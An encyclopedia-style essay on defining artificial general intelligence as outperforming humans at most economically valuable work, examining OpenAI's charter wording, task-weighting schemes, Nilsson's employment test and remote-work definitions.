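# Economically valuable work as the definition of general AI

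## Defining general AI by a list of tasks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do about as wide a range of things as a person can, about as well or better. Nobody has settled how wide the range must be or how well the system must perform. Under one family of definitions, a system is general if it does better than people at most of the work that employers and customers pay for. The best-known version comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, whose 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The general idea is older. *AGI*, a short survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, traces one definition to 1997, when Mark Gubrud wrote of systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind.

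When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra fits the definition, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, set the claim beside the sentence about economically valuable work in OpenAI's charter. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of such work. Readers therefore had no score linking the claim to the charter's definition.

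### What a claim of generality has to specify

Breadth and strength are separate properties. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser uses the pocket calculator as an example of a machine that is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as examples of systems that were general but barely articulate. A claim about human-level generality covers both properties.

A definition of general AI by a list of tasks has three parts. The first is the task population, the set of tasks on which the definition rests or from which a tester draws the test. The second is the weight of each task, which is its share of the total score. The third is a standard of performance, which covers how good the work has to be, whose work it is compared with, and how much time, money and help are allowed.

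Most published definitions leave open which tasks to use, how many tasks separate a narrow system from a general one, or how to set the human benchmark. Google DeepMind researchers proposed levels of AGI in 2023, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", and Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* observed that they had specified none of the three. Small differences in wording also affect which systems qualify. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares three companies' definitions: Microsoft describes a common view that AGI means AI matching people at all tasks, OpenAI requires AI to outperform them at most economically valuable work, and Google requires it to be at least as capable as they are at most cognitive tasks. A system that ties with a good professional on everything would meet the Microsoft and Google definitions but not OpenAI's.

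Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, calls such unstated choices hidden parameters, and used several families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a performance-based definition. Under the economic family, the result was inconclusive because evidence that the systems were replacing labour was lacking. The author did the scoring without a second rater, so the individual verdicts are open to argument, but they illustrate how the same evidence can satisfy one definition and be inconclusive under another.

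In a stronger, mathematical version of the point, Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that a claim of AGI is undefined, rather than false, if it omits the family of tasks, the probability of meeting each one, the measure of performance or the budget of resources. The probabilities act as weights, so a task that turns up in a tenth of random draws counts for a tenth of the average. Majumdar also proves that a very small shift in those probabilities can strip a system of its AGI status. For a plain average of scores from 0 to 1, moving one percentage point of weight from some tasks to others changes the result by at most 0.01. Such a shift matters when a system sits close to the pass mark, or when the definition demands success on nearly every task.

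### The weighted score

Put together, the choices give a simple formula:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here S is the system's overall score, n is the number of tasks, wᵢ is the weight of task i, and pᵢ is the system's performance on that task, measured against the chosen standard on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so S also lies between 0 and 1.

In an invented economy, 100 people work the same hours, and each does one of three tasks. Performance is the share of attempts that a competent professional would accept.

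| Task | Workers | Hourly pay | Weight by workers | Weight by total pay | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | 50 | $20 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Bookkeeping | 30 | $50 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reviewing contracts | 20 | $125 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Weighting by number of workers gives System A a score of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69 and System B a score of 0.59. Weighting by total pay lowers A's score to 0.51 and raises B's to 0.68, though neither system has changed. The two are equally good at bookkeeping, so its weight doesn't affect which one leads. A leads only when the weight of customer service is more than 1.25 times that of contract review.

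Equal weighting leaves the decision to whoever divides the work into tasks. With three tasks, equal weights give A 0.60 and B 0.63. If customer service is split into telephone, email and chat, with the same performance on each, there are five tasks and A wins by 0.72 to 0.58. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) addresses this problem of redundant tasks, and notes that when benchmark designers do use weights, they typically choose them arbitrarily.

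The standard of performance can also reverse a ranking. A led when the tasks were weighted by workers. Under the same weights, a system could instead get full credit for a task if at least half its attempts are acceptable, and no credit otherwise. B would then pass all three tasks and score 1.0, while A would fail contract review and score 0.8.

Rankings on real benchmarks also depend on how the tasks are weighted. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses an image recognition test whose tasks fall into three categories: natural, specialised and structured images. Its diagrams show which model comes out best under each possible division of weight among the three. A model called Rotation wins when structured images weigh heavily, but other divisions can favour other models. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer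 Feedback?* (2026) describes evaluation in which users may ask for different sets of weights, and each set produces its own ordering of the models.

### Simplicity or importance

The weights matter so much that it would help to have a reason for them, and theorists have proposed two: mathematical simplicity and importance to people. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) uses simplicity. It adds up an agent's performance over every environment that a computer could simulate (with some limits on total reward), and gives each environment the weight 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight. Some uneven weighting is unavoidable, because nobody can spread weight evenly over an infinite list, and this one keeps the tastes of any particular culture or species mostly out of the score. However, nobody can compute K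 exactly, and the ranking of two agents can reverse if the theorist picks a different reference computer for measuring program length. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while the score depends almost completely on those at or below 100. Under this weighting, the chess machine Deep Blue ranks below an elementary learner that keeps a table of what has worked before and usually repeats it. The other approach weights tasks by their importance to people, however long the program needed to describe them. Goertzel's *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) moves partly in this direction. It replaces the pure simplicity weights with assumptions about which goals and environments an agent is likely to face, to better capture the intelligence of humans and practical AI systems. Defining general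 AI by paid work is a version of the second approach that uses pay as evidence of how much a task matters.

Economically valuable work is only one basis for choosing the tasks. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the DeepMind researchers wanted tasks with any kind of real-world value, including social and artistic value. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) interprets this as a rejection of economic value as the sole test. It treats both positions as value judgements, but grants that the judgement is explicit in definitions based on economic value. Other researchers deliberately leave out economic value. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) tests the cognitive abilities that well-educated people commonly have, excludes specialised know-how with a market value, and does not try to predict automation.

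Legg and Hutter discussed an earlier proposal to define intelligence as doing well at a broad range of tasks. They counted deciding what the tasks should be, and how broad and important each one is, among the central problems of building an intelligence test. A labour market already provides a set of tasks and a measure of their importance, though perhaps not the right ones.

### The vocabulary of paid work

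Defining general AI by a list of tasks requires a few terms from labour economics. A *task* is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as checking a lease or reconciling a month's accounts. A *job* is one worker's position with one employer, and normally includes many tasks. An *occupation* is a category of jobs with similar tasks, so two bookkeepers at different firms have separate jobs in the same occupation. Official statistics mostly count people by occupation, and databases such as the US Department of Labor's O*NET list the tasks in each occupation.

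Employers pay a wage for a whole job, which makes it hard to use wages to weight individual tasks. A bookkeeper who earns $50 an hour isn't paid separately for reconciling accounts and chasing invoices, so a researcher has to divide the pay between them by some rule, such as the time each task takes.

The *wage bill* of an occupation is its total pay, or employment multiplied by average pay. In the invented economy above, the wage bill is $2,500 an hour for the 20 contract reviewers and $1,000 an hour for the 50 customer-service workers. Dividing each occupation's wage bill by the economy's total of $5,000 an hour gives the weights by pay in the table.

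*Value added* is broader than the wage bill. A bakery that sells $100 of bread and spends $40 on flour, fuel and other supplies has added $60 of value, which covers the bakers' wages, the owner's profit and some taxes. The total value added across an economy is its gross domestic product (GDP), apart from some adjustments for taxes and subsidies. An industry that runs on expensive machinery can have high value added and a small wage bill, while a care home is more likely to have a large wage bill relative to its value added. "Economically valuable" could refer to either quantity. OpenAI's test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), used more than one kind of statistic. It took 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, and used official lists of work activities to check how much of each occupation its tasks covered.

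### Why paid work appealed

OpenAI gave no argument for its definition in the charter, where the definition takes up half a sentence of the mission statement. The case for it is fairly easy to reconstruct, though, and much of it rests on the weaknesses of other tests.

The obvious attraction of defining general AI by paid work is the breadth of that work. People earn money by arguing in court, mending boilers, teaching children and auditing banks, and a puzzle designer is unlikely to come up with a list as varied. The work is also observable, since it leaves behind documents, repairs and satisfied or angry clients, and governments already count who does it. Its prices supply weights that a benchmark designer would otherwise have to invent, and they let a buyer compare what a human and a machine charge for the same result. Brockman made a similar argument at Astra's launch, where, according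 to TechRepublic, he told reporters that buyers want to know the price per task.

Another worry is that the listed tasks may be toy problems. The term AGI caught on around the turn of the century among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single skills such as chess, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American. Later tests drew a similar complaint. The computer scientist Ben Recht called ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles meant to measure flexible reasoning, "so specific and weird" in an interview for Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. Professional exams look more serious, but Mitchell objects that a machine with a good score may be unable to do what a person with that score could do. Paid work is less open to these objections, because if a system does an accountant's job, nobody needs to infer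 from a test that it could. The advantage shrinks when researchers replace the job with a sample of similar tasks, since that is again an exam, though a much more realistic one.

Outsiders can also test the claim to some extent. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever defines AGI determines when someone can announce its arrival, and that a criterion is less independent when it comes from a company with a financial stake in the verdict, even if the criterion is sound. OpenAI wrote the definition in its charter, but it does not compile the employment and wage statistics, so a sceptic can use them to build a task list and weight the tasks without the company's help.

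## What "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" means

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in eleven words and doesn't explain any of them. Brockman and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever came closest to an official commentary in *The OpenAI Mission*, where they wrote of "automated systems" and asked readers to imagine a computer that does a wide range of work with "minimal human input". Later statements are less helpful. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* has a different definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, uses the term without defining it. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reports that when a reporter asked Brockman at the Astra launch whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" that no longer triggered anything in a contract. Anyone applying the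 charter's definition therefore has to interpret each part, and the interpretation can decide whether a given system qualifies.

### Highly autonomous

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) finds two definitions of autonomy in use. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 defines it as the absence of outside control or oversight, while other writers define it as the ability to act in a complex environment and adapt to it. A thermostat that runs all winter unwatched meets the first definition, though it can do almost nothing. A system that could run a pharmacy alone meets the second, even if the law requires a pharmacist to sign off every prescription.

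*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at DeepMind (2023), proposes six levels of autonomy alongside its levels of AGI. At the lowest level, people work without AI. At the second-highest, the AI leads the work while a person gives guidance or does some of the subtasks. At the highest, the AI is fully autonomous, though it should still consult people when necessary. The charter's phrase "highly autonomous" could describe either of the top two levels. Morris and colleagues treat the level as a decision for designers and users, who may limit a very capable system's autonomy for safety or legal reasons. If the charter requires a system to operate unsupervised in practice, then whether it is AGI depends partly on how its owners choose to run it.

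It seems fairer to allow a machine as much supervision as a person in the same job gets than to require it to work unsupervised, since few employees do. A junior lawyer's drafts, for example, go to a partner. The cost of any extra supervision would then count as part of the cost of the machine's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) divides work that is cheap to automate into work that is affordable to check and work that is not. Suppose an analyst writes a sound report for $500 and a machine writes one for $5. If an expert at $75 an hour needs eight hours to find the machine's mistakes, its report costs $605 in total.

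### Outperform humans

A system could outperform people on quality, cost or speed, and the charter doesn't mention any of these. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do on his own, but does it faster. Astra therefore outperforms him on speed, but may not on quality. Other definitions are more explicit. Aguilera Briones cites surveys that ask experts when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a much harder test than outperforming them on one measure.

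Comparing the quality of AI and human work also requires choosing between average and worst-case performance. *When will AI transform the economy* points out that a person's best and worst work tend to be fairly close in quality, while an AI system can be both brilliant and unreliable. A system that keeps better books than an accountant on average may still be a bad choice if one set of accounts in two hundred contains a ruinous error.

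"Humans" is just as open to interpretation. The median adult can't perform surgery or fly an airliner, so a machine could beat that adult at most skilled occupations and still be no use to an employer. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. Their "Competent" level starts at the 50th percentile of those adults, "Expert" at the 90th and "Exceptional" at the 99th. They match OpenAI's definition to the 99th percentile, which looks high if the point is to replace labour, because an employer has a reason to replace a median worker as soon as a machine does the same work for less. Morris and colleagues expect job displacement to become a serious risk at the 90th percentile.

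The definition also leaves open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. This could matter more than the percentile. Someone who uses the system and improves its work even slightly will produce better work than the system alone. It would therefore be almost impossible for the system to outperform people with access to it on quality until human contributions were worth nothing. Outperforming unaided people is much easier, but fewer and fewer people work unaided.

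### Most

"Most" presumably means more than half, but it is unclear what should be counted. In the invented economy below, each of five industries has a single occupation, and an AI system outperforms the workers in the first three.

| Occupation | Hours | Hourly pay | Wage bill | Value added | Does the AI win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants | 15 | $60 | $900 | $1,000 | Yes |
| Translators | 10 | $50 | $500 | $600 | Yes |
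| Programmers | 15 | $100 | $1,500 | $2,000 | Yes |
| Carers | 45 | $20 | $900 | $1,000 | No |
| Oil workers | 15 | $80 | $1,200 | $3,400 | No |
| **Total** | **100** | | **$5,000** | **$8,000** | |

The system outperforms humans in three of five occupations, or 60%. Those three account for only 40% of the hours worked, because caring takes so much time. They account for 58% of wages, because programmers earn a lot, but only 45% of value added, because the oil industry earns large profits on its equipment. The system is therefore AGI when measured by occupations or wages, but not by hours or value added. The count of occupations also depends on how finely statisticians divide the work. If they split carers into three occupations, the system outperforms humans in only three of seven.

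"Most economically valuable work" could also mean either most jobs or most of the tasks in each job. One system might do all the tasks in 60% of jobs, and another might do 60% of the tasks in every job. Both cover 60% of the work, but only the first seems to fit "highly autonomous", because an employer could give it whole jobs, while the second would need a human to do the rest of every job.

Some writers set the threshold well above half. METR reserves the term AGI for AI that takes over nearly all non-physical work and does it as well as an expert would, even on projects that last months. Aguilera Briones mentions forecasters who ask about more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025. Others keep the threshold at half but specify what to measure. In the interview *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), the Anthropic co-founder describes an "economic Turing test". An employer contracts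 an agent for one to three months and then decides whether to hire it. If the employer says yes and the agent turns out to be a machine, it passes for that role. Mann's threshold is about 50% of "money-weighted jobs", which corresponds to the wage column in the table. He adds that the exact threshold doesn't matter much, which is reasonable if systems improve quickly across all jobs at once. If they improve unevenly, they could reach half of occupations years before or after they reach half of wages.

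### Economically valuable

Suppose a plumber charges $150 to mend a leaking pipe. The job costs the plumber $90 in time and parts, saves the householder $2,000 of damage, and saves the neighbour downstairs another $500. "Economically valuable" could refer to the price ($150), the cost ($90), the value to the buyer ($2,000), or the value to society before subtracting the cost ($2,500). Official statistics mostly record prices, but they record costs for services that governments provide free.

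The price of something can be far below its benefit. The economist Diane Coyle (2026), in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, notes that electricity generation makes up only about 2% of UK GDP, although the rest of the economy depends on it. The price of electricity reflects what it costs to supply a bit more, and is a poor measure of what people would lose if all of it disappeared. A machine that ran every power station in the UK would score only about 2 out of 100 if tasks were weighted by their share of GDP.

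Housework and family care are the largest kind of work with no price. GDP leaves out this unpaid household production, according to Statistics Canada. Statisticians usually estimate its value by counting the hours and assigning a wage to each. The Centre for the Study of Living Standards, a Canadian research institute, describes two main ways to choose the wage. The *opportunity cost* method uses what the person could have earned in paid work during that hour. The *replacement cost* method uses what it would cost to hire someone for the task. If a lawyer who earns $100 an hour spends an hour cooking dinner, that hour is worth $100 by opportunity cost and perhaps $20 by replacement cost.

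Statistics Canada's *Estimating the economic value of unpaid household activities in Canada* puts the value of unpaid household work in 2019 at C$860.2 billion by opportunity cost before deductions. That equals 37.2% of GDP and is more than manufacturing, wholesale and retail combined. By replacement cost, the value was C$581.6 billion, or 25.2% of GDP. Women's share of the value also depends on the method. Women did 60.1% of the unpaid hours that year, but Statistics Canada's *Women's share of unpaid household work, 2015 and 2019* puts their share of the value at 58.7% by replacement cost and 56.9% by opportunity cost. The opportunity cost method reflects pay gaps in the labour market, since it assigns a lower value to an hour of housework when the person doing it would earn less elsewhere.

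These differences are big enough to change the answer to "most". Take a system that outperforms people at work worth 65% of Canada's GDP and does no housework. Adding housework at replacement cost raises the total from 100 to 125.2, so the system's share falls to 52%. Adding it at opportunity cost raises the total to 137.2, and the share falls to 47%. (GDP includes profits as well as pay, so this is only a rough comparison. Against wages alone, housework would weigh more.)

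Leaving housework such as laundry out of the charter's definition seems to matter little for capability. Cooks, cleaners and nannies do similar work for money, so the task population already includes these skills, though it gives them too little weight. This argument is less convincing for raising a child or looking after a dying parent, where part of the value depends on who does it.

Open-source software is a similar case, except that a single piece of work can benefit millions of people. The Linux operating system, for example, is free to copy. Some of its programmers are volunteers, and others are paid by companies that use it. Its value to users is far greater than the cost of writing it, because each copy is useful and costs almost nothing to make. Weights based on pay would include the salaried programmers but miss the volunteers and nearly all of the benefit to users.

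Basic scientists earn salaries, but their results usually have no price. National accountants generally value publicly funded research at what it costs. By that measure, a theorem that nobody ever uses is worth as much as one that later makes secure online payments possible, if both cost the same to produce. Scientists are also a small part of the workforce. A system that outperformed all of them and nobody else would outperform humans at only a very small share of economically valuable work, yet it might change the economy more than one that outperformed every clerk.

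Some work has the opposite problem, because people pay for it even though it adds little or nothing to what society has. If two heirs dispute a $1 million estate and each spends $100,000 on lawyers, $200,000 of legal work enters the statistics and the heirs are left with $800,000 between them. The work is valuable to each client, who might lose without a lawyer. A lawsuit can also benefit everyone else if the court clarifies the law, but wage statistics don't separate that benefit from the fight over the money. The economist Anton Korinek gave a similar example on the Clearer Thinking podcast: when crime rises and people hire more security guards, GDP goes up, but society is no better off than before the crime.

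Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the whole criterion. In *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026), she says it favours productivity over care, ethical judgement and democratic reasoning. Part of her complaint is about how much weight these qualities get, since nurses and judges are paid and their work therefore has some economic value. Morris and colleagues similarly concede that creativity and emotional intelligence may count indirectly, when they help someone sell a novel or run a company. But they doubt that this captures all of intelligence, and someone who defends the criterion by pointing to wages has no obvious way to find out how much is missing.

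### The cheap worker, the patchwork and the one that cannot learn

An AI system could do every job slightly worse than a person, at a hundredth of the price. *When will AI transform the economy* gives the example of a firm that translates books, where a human translator charges $60 an hour and needs 300 hours, or $18,000 a book. The system would charge $180. If "outperform" refers to quality, the system doesn't outperform humans at any job. If it refers to value for money, the system outperforms the translator whenever the loss of quality matters less to the publisher than the $17,820 saved. Many publishers would accept that trade, though an airline buying engine maintenance might not. The system would have enormous economic effects, but it wouldn't meet the charter's definition if "outperform" refers to quality, which is the most natural reading.

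The low price also makes it harder to say that the system is worse. For the price of one human translation, the publisher could order a hundred from the machine. If there is a cheap way to pick out the best passages, the final book may be better than the translator's. A tester therefore has to decide whether to compare results per attempt, where the machine is worse, or per dollar, where it might be better. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson's "employment test" of 2005, which *Unsocial Intelligence* describes, avoids this choice by measuring the fraction of human jobs that machines can do *acceptably*. The cheap system passes that test wherever slightly worse translations are acceptable.

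Read literally, OpenAI's charter also covers a set of narrow programs, one for each of several hundred occupations, that together do most paid work better than people. The charter uses the plural "systems", and Aguilera Briones reads such definitions as covering a "collection of systems", though nobody would call the tax program or the radiology program general. If a person has to choose the right program each time, the collection isn't very autonomous. If software chooses, a customer may be unable to tell the collection from a single general system, at least until a new kind of job appears for which nobody has written a program.

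A single narrow machine can affect most work if most work is alike. *Researchers propose a taxonomy for artificial general intelligence*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, jokes that in the early 1900s, when farming was 70% of the world's work, the charter's definition would have described the internal combustion engine. The joke identifies a real gap in the definition, which has no separate requirement of generality and so relies on the variety of paid work to ensure that a system is general. It is a little unfair, though, because a tractor needed a driver and so wasn't autonomous.

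I think most readers will find that the hardest case is a system that does most existing work better than people but can't learn a new job.

A system that already had the required skills but couldn't learn new ones would pass on the day of the test. Morris and colleagues would not accept it as general, because they regard the ability to learn new skills as a prerequisite for generality. Its weakness might show up sooner than a list of occupations suggests, since people do a good deal of learning within a job. A new office manager spends weeks finding out which supplier is always late and how the director likes the minutes. A test made of one-day tasks with full instructions would miss this weakness, but Mann's trial of up to three months would probably catch it. If developers can retrain the system for a new job in a week, though, employers may not care that it couldn't have taught itself.

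### Skill and intelligence

A more basic objection is that skill at many jobs isn't general intelligence. If two people can do the same ten jobs equally well, but one needed forty years of training and the other needed one year, a test of job performance would give them equal scores, although most people would call the second more intelligent. The AI researcher François Chollet, whose view Aguilera Briones summarises, therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it wasn't prepared for.

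*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) also separates definitions based on doing tasks from those based on learning to do them. Its table of faulty definitions lists the charter's sentence twice, once as inconsistent, because a subset of tasks chosen for their economic worth isn't general, and once as impossible to assess, because the tester would need an ever-growing set of tasks. Fixing the list at one date, as the forecasters do with the roles of 2025, would deal with much of the second complaint. The first is harder to answer, but it applies to nearly every definition, including those based on human abilities, since Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans aren't general either.

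One proposal would replace AGI with an intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also fill gaps where humans are incapable. Its proponents say that speed of adaptation is a clear measure. But someone still has to decide which tasks are important, and a system may adapt quickly to one kind of new task and slowly to another. A definition based on learning therefore also has to specify which tasks to include and how much weight to give each one.

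Defenders of the charter usually reply that OpenAI meant to mark a point at which AI has large consequences, not to offer a theory of the mind. Aguilera Briones gives this as the strongest defence of economic definitions: people care about AGI because of what it will do to work, so a definition might as well measure that. Defenders can also accept his further points that economic value is not a cognitive property and that a machine can displace a worker through low cost and large scale without matching human thought.

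The historical evidence partly supports the reply. Brockman and Sutskever described AGI by its impact when they compared it to "a hyper-effective company" and illustrated the comparison with a network of computerised doctors that provides cheap healthcare to everyone. But in the same post they traced AGI back to the founding ambition of AI research, to build "a machine that thinks", and OpenAI's other definition, about systems smarter than humans, concerns cognition. The founders seem to have expected the thinking and the economic effects to arrive together, and if so, they had little reason to define AGI by one rather than the other.

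If the definition is meant to identify economic consequences, it also has to predict them, but a capable system may go unused. Morris and colleagues point out that legal, social or ethical obstacles may keep a system from doing work it is technically able to do. They prefer to define AGI by potential, so that a regulator's decision doesn't affect whether a system qualifies. That makes the definition a better measure of capability but a less reliable indicator of economic change. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a Princeton researcher who leads a team that evaluates AI agents argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Mann agrees that institutions change slowly, but still expects a machine that passes his test for half of money-weighted jobs to have massive effects on GDP and employment. They disagree mostly about how long employers, regulators and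 customers would take to respond, which a test of machine capability doesn't measure.

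## From all jobs to remote jobs

Testing machines on whole jobs can detect learning and improvising that a set of one-day tasks would miss. Nils Nilsson proposed such a test in his 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* His test covered every kind of paid job. Most later versions cover only jobs that a person could do at a computer, which make up a much smaller part of the economy.

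### Nilsson's employment test

Nilsson wanted an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text and tries to tell whether the other party is a machine. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. He proposed measuring progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

Nilsson illustrated the range of jobs with a sample of 22 titles from a listing called America's Job Bank. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces the sample, which includes computer programmer, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide, and marriage and family counsellor. On a generous count, a person could do eight of these jobs entirely at a computer. Nilsson expected some colleagues to complain that nobody would ever automate all of them. He replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant,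 since humans do all of these jobs.

Nilsson does not specify how to weight jobs in his scoring rule. The "fraction of these jobs" could count each job title once or each worker once. Counting titles would give geographers as much weight as retail salespeople, while counting workers would give them almost none.

Nilsson first wrote as if programs had to automate the jobs completely, but MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) points out that later in the article he required only that machines be able to do them. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI.) He relaxed the requirement partly because many present jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. MIRI suggested making the test practical with a fixed list of important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's licence.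 No single person could pass them all, which seems unfair to the machine. MIRI answered that an unusually able person might pass nearly all of them after a lifetime of training for each, and that a general machine should be able to train itself much faster. But Melanie Mitchell's objection to judging machines by their exam scores applies here too, because a licensed driver also has to deal with problems outside the exam, such as a locked loading bay.

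Nilsson preferred jobs to conversation as a test because of what he thought AI was for. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) explains that he cared whether a machine could do the useful things people do, whereas the Turing test is about imitating people. Pat Hayes and Ken Ford rejected both the Turing test and the goal of human-level AI, arguing that aeroplanes don't imitate birds and that human thinking is not in short supply. In a history of the field, Nilsson (2010) answered that the expense of employing people was a reason to expect researchers to keep pursuing human-level AI.

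The employment test also dealt with another common complaint about the Turing test. *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005) reports that critics thought the Turing test relied too much on language and had too little connection to the physical world. The employment test includes physical work, such as washing dishes and helping roofers.

Nilsson hoped that the machines that passed would be "educable" systems, which people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, and he argued against building a special-purpose program for each job. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, quoted this as a practical goal for a field that couldn't agree on a detailed way to measure general intelligence. However, a collection of special-purpose programs could earn the same score as an educable system.

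### The drop-in remote worker

More recent definitions often keep the job as the unit but leave out physical work. The best-known example is the "drop-in remote worker", from Leopold Aschenbrenner's long essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and then founded an investment firm focused on AGI (Axios, 2024), expected AI to change from a tool into something more like a replacement for a remote worker, with expert-level models working beside people as colleagues. "Drop-in" suggests that a firm could give the system an account and a manager, as it would a new employee, without first reorganising the work around it.

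Other definitions also exclude physical work. METR's threshold covers nearly all non-physical work, and DeepMind's levels of AGI count only non-physical tasks, as Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?*

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026), the AI researcher who founded DeepLearning.AI, turns the idea into a procedure called the Turing-AGI Test. The candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software, but no webcam. A judge designs several days of work and doesn't reveal it in advance. For example, the candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback as it works. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

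Each part of the procedure responds to a weakness in an older test. When the Loebner Prize competition ran the Turing test, Ng writes, programs needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges. With fixed benchmarks, developers end up tuning their models to the published questions, at least indirectly. Keeping the job secret avoids this, and the training period tests whether the machine can learn. The length of the trial also matters. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed three sets of paid digital tasks, including the Remote Labor Index, and concluded that high scores wouldn't imply the automation of whole professions, because the tasks are too self-contained.

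Ng doesn't say how many jobs the judge should try, and the number affects how hard the test is to pass. Suppose a system can do 80% of remote jobs as well as a skilled person. It has an 80% chance of passing if the judge picks one job at random, but only about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of passing all ten if the judge picks ten. One trial is therefore weak evidence of generality, but ten would take weeks and require ten skilled professionals for comparison. Judges also don't have to pick at random, so one who looks for jobs that are hard for machines could fail a system that another judge would pass.

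### What the restriction leaves out

Early in the Covid pandemic, Dingel and Neiman estimated the size of the remote economy in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020). They classified every occupation by whether people could do it entirely from home, and combined the result with employment counts. In the United States, 37% of jobs qualified, and those jobs accounted for 46% of all wages.

The share of wages is higher because jobs that people can do from home usually pay more. These remote jobs have 46% of the wages and 37% of the workers, so their average pay is 0.46 / 0.37, or about 1.24 times the average for all jobs. The other jobs have 54% of the wages and 63% of the workers, so their average pay is about 0.86 times the average for all jobs. Average pay is therefore about 45% higher in remote jobs than in the rest.

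A machine that did every remote job in America better than people would cover 46% of wages and less than half of jobs, so it wouldn't meet the standard in OpenAI's charter of outperforming humans at "most" economically valuable work. If the standard were "most remote work" instead, the machine would need to cover only a little over 23% of national wages, less than half of what the charter's wording requires.

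The estimates are rough for this purpose. Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?* reports that Dingel and Neiman regard 37% as an upper bound on the share of jobs that people can plausibly do entirely from home, and that only a little over 5% of Americans worked from home before the pandemic. But counting whole jobs also misses the computer work inside other jobs, such as a surgeon's notes or a builder's invoices. "Remote" also isn't quite the same as "non-physical", since a hotel manager does mostly mental work but has to be in the hotel.

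CEPR's *How many jobs can be done at home?*, a summary of the study, also warns that remote and on-site jobs probably depend on each other. An architect can draw from home, but the drawings are worth little if nobody can pour concrete. The 46% is the share of wages that remote workers earn while everyone else is working too, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the output of a separate economy that machines could run alone.

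Dingel and Neiman found, in a comparison with 85 other countries, that poorer economies have a smaller share of jobs that people can do from home. A machine that can do remote jobs would therefore cover less of the work in a poor country than in a rich one. A definition based on remote work fits the labour market of a rich country much better than one where most people farm.

### Similar wordings, different dates

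Surveys show how much forecasts of general AI depend on its definition. One common milestone is "high-level machine intelligence", reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This seems to include physical tasks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, many of them junior AI professionals. Half of the group expected this milestone by 2030, and 90 per cent expected it by 2040.

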